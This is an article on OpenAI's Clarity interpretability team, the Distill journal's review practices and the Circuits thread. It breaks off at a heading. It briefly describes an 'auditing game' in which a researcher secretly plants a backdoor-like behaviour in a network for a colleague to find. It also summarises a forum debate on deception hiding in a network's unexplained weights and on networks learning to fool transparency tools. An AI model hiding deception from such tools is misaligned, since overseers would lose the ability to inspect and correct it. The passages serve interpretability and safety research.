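# OpenAI's Clarity team and the Distill journal, from the Circuits thread to the 2021 hiatus

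## The team, the journal and the people they shared

Distill was an online, peer-reviewed machine learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021. It specialised in clear explanation, often with diagrams that readers could operate in their browsers. OpenAI's Clarity team researched interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks and how they produce their outputs. Chris Olah, a Canadian researcher, co-founded the journal and led the team. In March 2020, Distill began publishing the team's best-known work, a series of short articles called the Circuits thread. Olah left OpenAI in December 2020, and Distill's editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021.

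### What the Clarity team studied

Olah came to OpenAI in 2018 from Google Brain, Google's neural network research group, where he had begun with a two-year internship. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said he moved because he had a strong and very idiosyncratic idea of how to do interpretability research and wanted to build a group around it. He also wanted to share the work publicly while it was in progress. He and his superiors at Google agreed, apparently without bad feeling, that Google was probably the wrong place for this, so he founded the Clarity team at OpenAI.

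Chris Olah was drawn to a puzzle that comes from the way engineers make neural networks. A network consists of many simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier neurons and puts out one number, its activation. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron's activation raises or lowers the next one's. A training procedure runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the errors are small. The result is a working program that no one wrote by hand. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah compared such a network to an alien organism that had landed on Earth with abilities no human could program. He thought biologists would fight each other for the right to study it.

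A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to, such as a curve or a patch of fur. Sometimes a feature corresponds to a particular combination of several neurons' activations, called a direction, instead of a single neuron. A circuit is a small group of features and the weights that connect them, which researchers study as one computation. In one circuit that the team found in many image networks, some neurons detect dogs facing left, others detect dogs facing right, and later neurons combine the two. The team mainly studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network of about 10,000 neurons that Google researchers had built in 2014.

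*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is the fullest contemporary description of the team's aims. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across most kinds of task.) The essay's writer discussed it with Olah at length but warned that the interpretation was the writer's own. Most interpretability research at the time tried to approximate what a network does in particular cases. Olah believed that researchers willing to do the work, inspecting every neuron if necessary, could translate a whole network into something like readable code. The code might be as long as the kernel of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the network.

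Safety was a large part of the team's motive. With good enough tools, developers could inspect a system before release and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. The team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance to make it classify any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a second had to work out the change by examining the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. The aim of another line of work, model diffing, was to compare two networks systematically and describe their differences in terms of concepts.

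The circuits that researchers had understood were far smaller than the systems that worried people. In 2021 Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (a network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was optimistic about closing this gap, but called it the main drawback of the approach.

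### How Distill began

Distill is older than the Clarity team. Olah and Shan Carter, a software engineer, were both at Google Brain when they launched it formally on 20 March 2017. In the announcement on Google's research blog, Carter and Olah (2017) promised a journal, prizes for outstanding work, and tools for making interactive articles. They named OpenAI, DeepMind (an AI laboratory) and YC Research (the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator) as collaborators.

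The backers published announcements the same day. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, writing for Y Combinator, credited Olah and Carter with the vision and most of the execution. Michael Nielsen sat on the journal's steering committee and knew Olah well. He had taught Olah about neural networks in Toronto and, as Olah remembers it, treated him much like a graduate student. OpenAI's post, by Brockman and Karpathy (2017), in *Distill*, named Andrej Karpathy as a committee member, and DeepMind's, by Mohamed and King (2017), in *Distill*, named Shakir Mohamed. Ian Goodfellow, a well-known machine learning researcher, was also a member. OpenAI was supporting the journal the year before it hired the journal's co-founder.

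The prize had an endowment of $125,000, from which the organisers expected to make awards of $10,000 each. Distill listed five funders: Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Olah and Open Philanthropy each gave $25,000. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under risks from advanced AI, according to its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*. The prize was legally separate from the journal, and work published anywhere could win. In their first progress report, Distill (2018), the editors admitted that they had 59 submissions and no winner. Some entries were lecture series many hours long, which they had no good way to judge.

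The journal's independence is harder to judge. Carter and Olah called it an independent organisation, and its nominal publisher was a "Distill Working Group" of researchers, mostly around San Francisco. In *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), published in The Scholarly Kitchen, the publishing executive Kent Anderson wrote that he had found no sign that the group existed as a legal entity, that Google owned the journal's web domain, and that the editors had not answered his emails. He suspected that Distill was a Google house journal. That is too simple, because its backers included OpenAI and Y Combinator's research arm, which competed with Google for researchers. But the journal did depend on a few people who shared an employer.

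Sources also differ on when Distill began, mostly because they count different things. The first article dates from September 2016. The editors labelled that issue Volume 1, Issue 9 so that issue numbers would match the months, as they explain in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians*. They later described the months before the March 2017 launch as informal operation, so the journal formally began with the launch. Their farewell statement of July 2021 uses both counts, referring to "five years" of supporting authors and "four years" of testing a theory. The third date, 2018, comes from the host's introductions to the two 80,000 Hours interviews. It looks like an error, though Olah did change jobs that year, because by August 2018 the editors were already looking back on more than a year of formal publication.

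### Research debt and the adapter theory

Olah wanted a journal partly for personal reasons. On the day of the launch, he wrote on his blog, colah (2017), that he had long felt insecure about his work. Most of his explanatory articles had taken him 50 to 200 hours. Readers had opened them more than two million times, and some university courses used them. But he was mainly explaining other people's discoveries in a profession that rewards new ones, and the work often felt illegitimate to him. He responded to this insecurity with the idea of research debt.

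Research debt is the growing difficulty a field faces when people publish ideas without explaining them well. The term is modeled on technical debt, programmers' term for the trouble that hasty code causes for anyone who later builds on it. Research debt includes bad explanations, clumsy notation, poor definitions and important ideas that nobody has fully developed.

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) models the effort that N researchers need to follow one another's work. If each spends effort *a* explaining their own ideas and effort *b* understanding each of the others', the load on each person is roughly *a* + *bN*. Explaining more carefully raises *a* but lowers *b*. In a group of 101, an author who spends 20 extra hours on an explanation and saves each colleague one hour saves the field 100 hours in total. As the group grows, *bN* makes up most of the load, until nobody can keep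 up. People then retreat into narrower specialities and the field fragments.

This argument rests on arithmetic, and the essay contains no measurement of any field's debt. Its account of why so few researchers do this work, when it benefits everyone so much collectively, is more debatable. Olah and Carter considered the cynical answer, that researchers like their work to look difficult, but thought it a minor factor. In their experience, plenty of people wanted to write good explanations but lacked a career path, role models and, most fundamentally, colleagues who would count an explanation as a real research contribution.

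Because of that diagnosis, Distill was founded as an "adapter" between traditional and online scientific publishing, as the editors put it in their farewell, Distill (2021). It would turn explanations, visualisations and interactive articles into publications that a hiring or promotion committee knew how to count. This required the formal features of a journal, so Distill had peer review, a serial number, permanent identifiers for its articles and a place in Google Scholar, the search engine that tracks academic citations. The editors argued on the journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, that without such a venue, authors often had to duplicate their work in a conventional "proxy" paper to get any credit for it.

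*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a more ambitious version of the same idea. Olah wanted machine learning researchers to put more effort into understanding their models, but they would not switch to that work unless they could build careers on it. Credit in the field went mainly to conference papers that beat the previous best score on a standard test. On this view, the journal and the Clarity team were parts of one plan, in which the team would do the new research and the journal would make it respectable.

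The theory assumed that institutions would take unusual work more seriously if it appeared in a journal, and that lack of credit was the main thing stopping people from producing it. Olah's own career fit the first assumption poorly, because he had become a research scientist at Google without a degree while publishing much of his work on a personal blog. He and Carter knew this, and replied that such informal support was too unreliable for others to plan a career around. Their reply was reasonable in 2017, but by July 2021 the editors had given up both assumptions.

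### The people in both

OpenAI seems never to have published a list of the Clarity team's members. The nearest thing is the author line of *Zoom In*, the article that opened the Circuits thread in March 2020: Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, all then at OpenAI. It includes both founders of Distill. Goh had written one of the journal's most admired early articles, on a method for speeding up training, and Cammarata later helped draft its farewell statement. Because the team's leader edited the journal it published in, conflicts of interest were bound to arise, and Distill handled them by bringing in outside researchers as acting editors.

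Carter had moved more recently than Olah. In March 2019 he still signed as a Google engineer on *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), Google's announcement of a joint project with OpenAI. The project's Distill paper, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), arranged averaged activations from InceptionV1 into a browsable map with recognisable features throughout, including buildings, food, animal ears and watery backgrounds.

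The team's other main paper outside the thread, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, appeared in March 2021. It reported that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, contains neurons that respond to the same idea in different forms. One neuron, for example, fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and images of his written name.

### After December 2020

Olah had left OpenAI three months before that paper came out. In the Fortune profile *Who is Chris Olah*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) counts him among seven employees who left in 2020 over concerns about AI safety. He founded Anthropic with the others and leads interpretability research there. The company is now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

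There seems to be no public statement of who took over the team he left, whether it kept its name, or when it ended. Interpretability research continued at OpenAI. Researchers in the company's alignment group, which worked on making AI systems do what people intend, developed an idea of Cammarata's into a method for using a language model to write explanations of features inside language models. In a 2024 announcement that the software developer Willison quoted on his blog, the company said it had broken down the internal activity of its model GPT-4 into 16 million patterns.

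In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), researchers trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero and found circuits simple enough to understand, including one that picks the correct closing quotation mark in a line of code. None of its six authors co-wrote *Zoom In*. One, Dan Mossing, leads OpenAI's current interpretability team, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme (*Dan Mossing*).

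## How Distill reviewed and edited articles

Distill could win credit for unusual articles only if other scientists accepted its peer review as legitimate. The editors announced their one major revision of the review process in August 2018 and kept the revised rules until they stopped taking submissions in 2021.

### A submission under the final rules

Authors wrote their articles as web pages in HTML, using Distill's template. They put the files in a repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and a record of every change to it. The repository could stay private as long as Distill's reviewers had access. Authors then emailed the editors to start the process. In Distill's guide for authors, the editors warned that a good article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate, and that they would consider only complete articles and judge them as submitted.

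An editor first decided whether the article seemed to fit the journal, which took about one to four weeks. Outside review took another one to three months. The editor picked reviewers for the perspectives the article needed, and they wrote their comments as GitHub "issues", the discussion threads programmers normally use to report bugs. Both stages could take much longer if the authors were slow to respond.

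When the editors published an article, they also made its whole repository public, including the reviews. If an article was not published, its authors could choose whether to share the reviews. Any reader could object to something in a published article at any time by opening a new issue. If the objection was significant and the author did not address it, Distill might display it in the article's margin.

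Distill reviewers considered whether an article advanced the research community's dialogue, communicated outstandingly well, and had scientific integrity. The reviewer worksheet divided these criteria into eleven scores from 1 to 5. One score was for the significance of the contribution, which could be a new result, a better explanation, or a new interface. Five were for communication, including the style of the diagrams and how readable the article was given the difficulty of its topic. The other five were for integrity, including whether the evidence supported the claims, whether a lay person could understand the stated limitations, and how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results. Conjecture was welcome if the author labelled it as such.

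The editors would not publish anything identical or substantially similar to work published elsewhere, and they were cautious even about work that authors had published informally. They had this rule because Distill had to look like a primary academic publication to make unusual formats legitimate, and they did not want people to see its articles as blog posts accompanying a preprint. The drawback for authors was that they could not also submit the same work to the conferences that brought most of the credit in their field.

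### What one repository shows

The editors' favourite example of their open process was *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017). It is about gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Momentum modifies this procedure so that each step also carries over part of the previous one.

Gabriel Goh calculated exactly how much momentum helps on a simple bowl-shaped error surface. The benefit depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the surface's steepest curvature to its shallowest. With the best settings, each step of plain gradient descent eventually multiplies the remaining error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). With momentum, the factor is (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). If κ is 100, these factors are about 0.98 and 0.82, so each step removes about 2% of the error without momentum and 18% with it. Readers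 can adjust the step size and momentum with sliders and watch the effect. In Distill's 2018 update, the editors wrote that turning this way of thinking into an interactive diagram had also exposed gaps in Goh's understanding.

The repository preserves the early drafts, the reviews and the later corrections. One reviewer, Matt Hoffman, signed his review. The other, who stayed anonymous, found two errors in the manuscript that Goh called non-trivial. Readers found more mistakes after publication. Osemwaro Pedro spotted an off-by-one error in an equation, and Dan Schmidt edited the entire article for typos and grammar.

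Goh's acknowledgments also show how much the editors did. Shan Carter completely redesigned many of the interactive figures and made the page run faster, while Chris Olah commented on everything from the structure to the alignment of the equations. In a 2025 thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced on the site frontpage, Olah called this a best case for an article the editors had not written themselves. He said they had spent many tens of hours on feedback. He could not remember any editor writing code for the article, though Goh's thanks to Carter suggest he may have forgotten some.

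### The end of mentoring

Distill at first tried to give every author the kind of help Goh had. The editors knew that most researchers lacked the design skills that Distill articles required, so they offered to teach them. By August 2018 they had concluded that they could not keep doing this, because mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article and they were volunteers with full-time research jobs.

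Distill had published 12 papers by then. At 20 to 80 hours each, they would have taken 240 to 960 hours of volunteer time, or 6 to 24 full-time weeks. This is only an illustration, since the editors never reported a total. It could be too high, because the editors wrote many of the papers themselves, or too low, because they also mentored authors whose articles never appeared.

Mentoring also put editors in an awkward position, because they had to decide whether to reject articles they had spent weeks improving. Some editors could not bring themselves to do either job properly, and the editors admitted that some authors got slow, indecisive reviews as a result. In August 2018, Distill therefore ended its policy of mentoring authors and required them to submit finished articles, although those who had already submitted could stay under the old rules.

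The reform also set rules for choosing acting editors when there was a conflict of interest. Until then, the editors had relied on members of the steering committee, usually Ian Goodfellow, to find someone independent. Under the new rules, they chose the acting editor themselves. That person had to belong to the relevant research community and be at arm's length from the authors, and was publicly named if the article was published. This was quicker but in one respect a weaker safeguard, because an editor with a paper under review now belonged to the small group that chose its acting editor.

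When Distill's editors announced the hiatus in 2021, they still described feedback and mentorship as the journal's largest function behind the scenes. They had cut back since the early days, when they spent more than 50 hours helping with some articles, but every article still needed significant work. So few authors could meet Distill's high standard without help that it was hard to enforce by rejection alone.

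### Readers, citations and a prize without a winner

The same 2018 update gave the journal's first audience figures: more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views. Its papers averaged 23 citations each in Google Scholar, which the editors said would place it in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard index. They called the comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal with only 12 papers can more easily make sure that most of them are influential. An average over so few papers is also a poor guide to how often a typical one was cited.

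The editors were especially pleased with the notebooks that came with several articles. A notebook is a document containing code that a reader can run and change in a browser, so someone who doubted a diagram could reproduce it within minutes and try a new experiment. More than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of those who had seen the articles with notebook links, which implies an audience of roughly 200,000. By most academic standards, 6,000 is a lot of people to try out the code behind a handful of papers.

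The Distill Prize went less well. The organisers had planned to choose winners by the end of each February, starting in 2018. By August they had given no award, which they blamed partly on their own perfectionism, and they now aimed to give it by Thanksgiving. No winner seems ever to have been announced, and Open Philanthropy, which administered the prize, names none on its grant page. When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy had estimated a 10% chance that the prize would not go ahead without its money. The prize got its funding, but like the journal, it also depended on a few perfectionists having time to read.

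### The charge of being a house journal

In June 2018, two months before the reform, Kent Anderson argued in The Scholarly Kitchen that Distill looked like a house journal for Google. He cited its unclear legal status and counted 26 authors across ten articles. He reported that 21 of them worked for Google, including 16 at Google Brain, and that 12 of the 26 had been Distill editors.

The last figure is misleading. Anderson reached it by adding six articles by Olah, five by Carter and one by Arvind Satyanarayan, a visualisation researcher who became an editor two months after his paper appeared. The total of 12 counts appearances by these three people. Distill's own list of articles allows a recount for the ten oldest entries.

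| What is counted | Total | Editors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Authors", as Anderson counted them | 26 | 12 | 46% |
| Names on the ten articles, repeats included | 28 | 12 | 43% |
| Different people | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Articles with at least one editor as author | 10 | 7 | 70% |

Anderson's figure for Google employees must also include repeats, since only 15 different people wrote the articles. He overstated how many authors were editors, but editors had written or co-written seven of the first ten articles, which is arguably more worrying than the figure he gave.

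The proportion fell later. Olah or Carter co-wrote six of the next 20 items, excluding the editors' own announcements. This count is generous because it treats the whole Circuits thread as one item.

Anderson's claim about Google itself is weaker. He suggested that the company kept quiet about Distill because admitting that it had a journal would expose it to a publisher's legal liabilities, but he had no direct evidence. Distill also kept publishing after both founders had moved to OpenAI, which would be strange for a Google house journal. He advised the editors to separate the journal from Google and to add an editorial board and a layer of management, so that people would take it seriously. Researchers were already reading and citing Distill without the board or the extra management. The separation was better advice, since it would have made clear who owned the journal, which readers could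 not work out for themselves.

In their August update, the editors did not mention Anderson, but they acknowledged the social ties among authors and editors and hoped that a larger editorial team would reduce the problem. They answered more fully in their 2021 farewell, writing that few people had the skills and enthusiasm to make interactive articles, so naturally many of those people were editors. Some editors had been invited to join only after publishing in the journal. Close editing could also amount to co-authorship, which authors sometimes offered the editors. The editors thought it was good that Distill published their own articles, but they had held back several to avoid the appearance of corruption.

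This is a good defence of the articles, but Anderson's complaint was about who decided to publish them. The public reviews help more on that point, because anyone can read how reviewers treated an editor's paper. Readers still can't tell whether an outsider's paper of the same quality would have been accepted, since the reviews of rejected papers stayed private unless the authors released them.

### A discussion article in 2019

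Distill's most unusual experiment with review involved a paper it had not published. In May 2019, *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, offered a new explanation of adversarial examples, which many researchers thought of as malfunctions. Adversarial examples are inputs altered very slightly to fool a network, such as a photograph of a dog that looks unchanged to a person but that the network classifies as a cat. Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks were picking up real patterns in the data, which predict the right answer well but are invisible to people and easy to disrupt. They called these patterns non-robust features.

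In their most surprising experiment, they trained a new network only on altered pictures whose labels looked wrong, such as dogs labelled as cats. It could still classify ordinary pictures. In a second experiment, they built a training set from the internal representations of a network that resisted adversarial attacks, and networks trained on it were partly resistant too.

The paper caused an intense debate online. Distill invited other researchers to comment on it and its authors to respond, and published the exchange in August as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). The researcher Ferenc Huszár had suggested the format. Olah edited the discussion. Some of the six commenters were already studying the paper's results when he approached them.

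Some commenters spent weeks on experiments. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, separately replicated the experiment with the altered pictures. No commenter reported a failed replication. Independent checks like these were valuable because researchers in this field have to invent both an attack and a defence, and can easily mistake a weak attack for a strong defence.

Goh also tested an alternative explanation, that some ordinary, robust features had leaked into the altered pictures. He found that leakage contributed a little to the results in one version of the experiment and saw no evidence of it in the other. Eric Wallace showed that a network could also learn something useful from another network's mistakes, so the effect was not limited to adversarial examples.

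Nakkiran (2019) made the most direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing about real pictures, and argued that these, at least, were simply bugs. The original authors replied that this was compatible with their view, because they had claimed only that non-robust features exist and give rise to adversarial examples. That claim is more modest than their paper's title, and the discussion was useful for getting them to state it clearly.

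*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also went through conventional review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The published one-paragraph summary describes the paper as very good, reports that the reviewers agreed early on its merits, and urges the authors to adopt the reviewers' suggestions. The full reviews may have gone deeper, but conference reviewers do not usually spend weeks repeating experiments.

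Distill's editors later concluded that reviewers would put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when a paper mattered to the field and their review counted as a scientific contribution. Each commenter got a citable publication from the discussion. But the editors had chosen a paper that was already widely debated, and few papers would attract six such commenters. They hoped to run more such discussions, but the journal's list of articles contains no others.

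## The Circuits thread and its outside contributors

The Clarity team's results were individually too small for a normal machine learning paper. Each naturally covered one circuit or one family of similar neurons, and a network of 10,000 neurons could contain hundreds of these. Nick Cammarata and colleagues admitted in *Curve Detectors* that they had been nervous about writing a whole paper on ten neurons. They had expected to understand the neurons in a week, but they spent months on them and came to think a complete account would fill a book.

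### The rules

Distill published Circuits as a thread, a growing collection of short articles and critical commentary on one narrow topic. It compared the format to a mix of Twitter thread, academic workshop and essay collection, and the editors thought it might turn out to be great or terrible. Articles in a thread could present work at an earlier stage than a full Distill paper, and the editors told readers to treat them as exploratory.

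They also hoped it would bring in more people. The thread had an open Slack channel where anyone could suggest an article and newcomers could ask for a small starter project. Experts in neighbouring fields would write comments. The citation for the whole thread listed every participant alphabetically, so even minor contributors shared the credit.

Admission to the thread worked differently from Distill's ordinary peer review. The thread's previous authors decided which articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if there was a disagreement. Since all six authors of the first article worked at OpenAI, the Clarity team had the first say over who could join. This was defensible at the start, when hardly anyone else had tried to read a network's weights this way, but it also meant that a critic of the approach had to persuade people who had committed their careers to it.

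### Nine articles and three claims

Distill published nine articles in the thread over 13 months:

- 10 March 2020: *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set out the research programme.
- April 2020: an overview of the first five layers of InceptionV1, which sorted their 1,056 neurons into families.
- June 2020: *Curve Detectors*, on how one family of neurons behaves.
- 8 December 2020: *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), on features that appear in many rotated, resized or recoloured copies.
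- 27 January 2021: *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), on neurons that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or blurred one on the other.
- 30 January 2021: *Curve Circuits* (2021), on how the network computes its curve detectors.
- 4 February 2021: *Visualizing Weights* (2021), on methods for drawing and reading weights.
- 5 April 2021: *Branch Specialization* (2021), on why related neurons gather in the same part of a divided layer.
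- 8 April 2021: *Weight Banding* (2021), on the horizontal stripes in the weights of the last layer of many image networks.

The last five came out within about ten weeks, after Olah had left OpenAI.

*Zoom In* made three claims. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in the space of neuron activations. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as features. The third, which the team called universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the claims were speculative. They modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the other turned out to be badly wrong.

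The team had detailed examples of features and circuits, but only what it called anecdotal evidence for universality. A couple of simple features, including curve detectors, kept turning up in different image networks and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. If universality held, researchers might one day draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. Otherwise, they would have to start again with each important network and hope that companies stopped replacing it every year.

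Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were also a known difficulty for the claim about features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can interpret separately. The team traced part of the problem to what they called superposition. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a dedicated car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The team suspected that this saves neurons and does little harm if cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

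### From ten neurons to a hand-built copy

Curve detectors were a good test case because they lay between features everyone accepted, such as edges, and features many researchers doubted, such as dog heads. They were also easy to test because anyone can draw a curve.

The ten neurons sit in an early layer of InceptionV1, and each responds most to curves at one angle. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron under study had responded to them. His labels matched its strong responses well, but were less consistent with its weak responses, which are far more common. When the team weighted each level of response by its size and how often it occurs, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the neuron's total output. They attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. That is plausible, because closer analysis found faint curves in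 many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none, but it is an interpretation, and it has to account for 45% of the output.

The drawn curves were more convincing. Some produced responses 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average, while straight lines and sharp corners produced much weaker ones. When the team rotated a picture, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew. The experiments also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations.

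The December article explained why ten neurons were easier to understand than they looked. They are roughly rotated copies of one another, a property called equivariance. In mathematical terms, a function *f* is equivariant if

*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

for every transformation *g* in some set. Here *x* is a patch of an image, *f*(*x*) is the list of the ten neurons' activations, and *g* is a rotation. Turning the patch has the same effect as moving the ten numbers along the list. The weights follow the same pattern. If *T* rotates a feature, then the weight from an earlier feature *a* to a later feature *b* roughly equals the weight from *T*(*a*) to *T*(*b*). A researcher who understands how the network builds one curve detector therefore understands most of how it builds the other nine.

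Olah and colleagues tested this idea by training a new network in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was terrible because they had not tried to tune it, but it learned curve, boundary and fur detectors much like those in InceptionV1. Checking a prediction was useful because researchers who mostly look at pictures can easily fool themselves. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) partly explains the symmetry. It proves that if a whole network is equivariant, and its parameters are identifiable in a suitable sense, then some choice of weights gives the same network with every layer equivariant. InceptionV1, trained mostly on upright photographs, is only loosely equivariant as a whole.

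*Curve Circuits* later explained the algorithm InceptionV1 uses to detect curves. The model builds its curve detectors mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. At each point along the curve, a detector has positive weights from earlier detectors for the same angle and negative weights from those for the opposite angle. In effect, it responds when many short pieces line up into one long arc.

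The team then built the algorithm by hand, using a small Python program Olah wrote to set the weights of hundreds of artificial neurons across five layers without training. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues compared the result with the real curve detectors on drawn curves of many sizes and angles, and the two responded in much the same way. This is the thread's best evidence that people can read an algorithm from a network's weights, because a wrong reading would probably have produced a copy that did not work. It does not prove that the reading was complete, since the real detectors also have many small weights whose purpose the team did not know.

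The thread moved more slowly than its founders had hoped. *Zoom In* listed the hand-built circuit among its arguments in March 2020, but the full article on it came out more than ten months later. The team also planned a third article on curves, comparing them across networks, but it never appeared in the thread. This is a pity, since it could have replaced some of the anecdotes about universality with measurements.

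### The other five percent

Some of the most interested readers were AI alignment researchers. Evan Hubinger, who had earlier written *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, recommended the essay on the AI Alignment Forum, their main discussion site, in a post also titled *Zoom In*. He thought the essay's three claims were concrete and testable enough to build a field on, and that finding a new circuit could now count as a legitimate scientific result.

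One reader worried that researchers would become very good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% hid what mattered most, such as deception or a search process with goals of its own. Several people replied:

- The essay was about understanding networks as a scientific question, and safety applications would come later. Researchers could rebuild the 95% they understood as a separate, transparent program and measure how much worse it performed.
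- Once researchers knew what made readable circuits form, they might be able to train networks to have more of them, and raise the share they understood to 99.9%.
- Something as large as deception was unlikely to end up in the unexplained part by chance. The network would have to be hiding it, and developers could use their partial understanding during training to stop it from becoming deceptive in the first place.

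The last reply is the most relevant to safety, and it drew an objection. Another reader took the work of Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples as a sign that networks naturally rely on patterns people can't see, without any intent to hide them. An important part of the computation might just be hard to untangle. The defender of the idea also conceded that training against a transparency tool might teach a network to fool the tool.

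The 95% figure was hypothetical, and the team was far from it. In slides for a June 2020 talk at the computer vision conference CVPR, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Chelsea Voss and colleagues acknowledged the worry about small weights in *Visualizing Weights*, writing that they did not know how much of the story these weights contained and that polysemantic neurons suggested it could be a lot.

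*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found curve detectors that the team had missed. It used sparse autoencoders, which break up a layer's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. The additional detectors were spread across neurons, so studying neurons one by one could not reveal them. Some neurons that had seemed meaningless also turned out to help represent understandable features. The team had described the ten neurons well, but its account was incomplete even for the most carefully studied family in the network. This supports the part of the first claim about directions and counts against relying on single neurons.

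*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic's successor to the thread, explains that superposition still makes it hard to read weights directly. In 2025, OpenAI tried to avoid the problem with sparse networks, an approach similar to one that Voss and colleagues had mentioned as a hope. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also gives early results on linking a sparse network to an ordinary one, so that people could use the readable network to explain the ordinary one.

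### Who took part

Many people joined the Slack channel, but few wrote anything for the thread. The channel had more than 300 members in June 2020, and Olah counted about 20 of them as active. About ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects, and there were several unpublished drafts. By the end of January 2021 the channel had more than 600 members.

The citation for the whole thread lists nine people. Seven of them gave OpenAI as their employer on at least one of the articles: the six who wrote *Zoom In*, and Voss. The other two, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, appear to have been outsiders. Neither was on the list of Clarity team members in Olah's slides, and Voss and colleagues later thanked Egan among the participants in the Slack channel. Egan and Lim co-authored *Visualizing Weights* and wrote a notebook for applying its methods in PyTorch, while Olah wrote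 the matching notebook for TensorFlow, another machine learning framework. Their notebook was useful and was the kind of small project newcomers had been promised, but no outsider led an article.

In *Zoom In*, the team wrote that Stefan Sietzen, an active member of the channel, had taken many of their ideas further and that they looked forward to his articles in the thread, but he is not among the nine names.

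Outsiders had more influence as critics. Vincent Tjeng commented on at least five of the nine articles. In 2019 the neuroscientist Brian Wandell pressed the team to measure how neurons respond as a stimulus gradually changes, and to study families of neurons. Both became central to the work on curves. Brice Ménard urged the team to look for structures larger than circuits, which led to *Branch Specialization*.

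That article also has what seems to be the only outside comment published in the thread. Some networks split a layer into branches, groups of neurons that cannot exchange information until the branches rejoin. Voss and colleagues found that related features tend to gather in one branch. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related features were in a branch with only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If features landed in branches at random, the odds would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. The branch also used larger filters than its neighbours, which could be another reason the curves gathered there. The team answered that the matching branch one layer earlier had filters of the same size but had specialised in colour. They suspected a feedback loop in training, in which the first half of a branch learns features that its second half can use, and the second half comes to rely on them.

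Matthew Nolan, a professor of neural circuits at the University of Edinburgh, and Ian Hawes, a PhD student there, wrote the comment. They were struck that the branches specialised without branch-specific instructions. Many neuroscientists would expect each area of the brain's cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. Nolan and Hawes suggested that the mechanisms that first separate the brain's pathways might be the ones that matter. They also proposed experiments, such as disabling units in an artificial network that correspond to the neurons damaged early in Alzheimer's disease and studying what the network could no longer do.

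The newsletter *Dynamically Typed* described this kind of invited commentary as one of the cool things about Distill. The commentary was thoughtful and came from well outside machine learning, but Distill had asked for critical commentary, and Nolan and Hawes were enthusiastic. Nolan had also commented on a draft of the article. The team had hoped to win over researchers who doubted that neurons had meaningful features at all, but none of them published a reply in the thread.

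### The second thread

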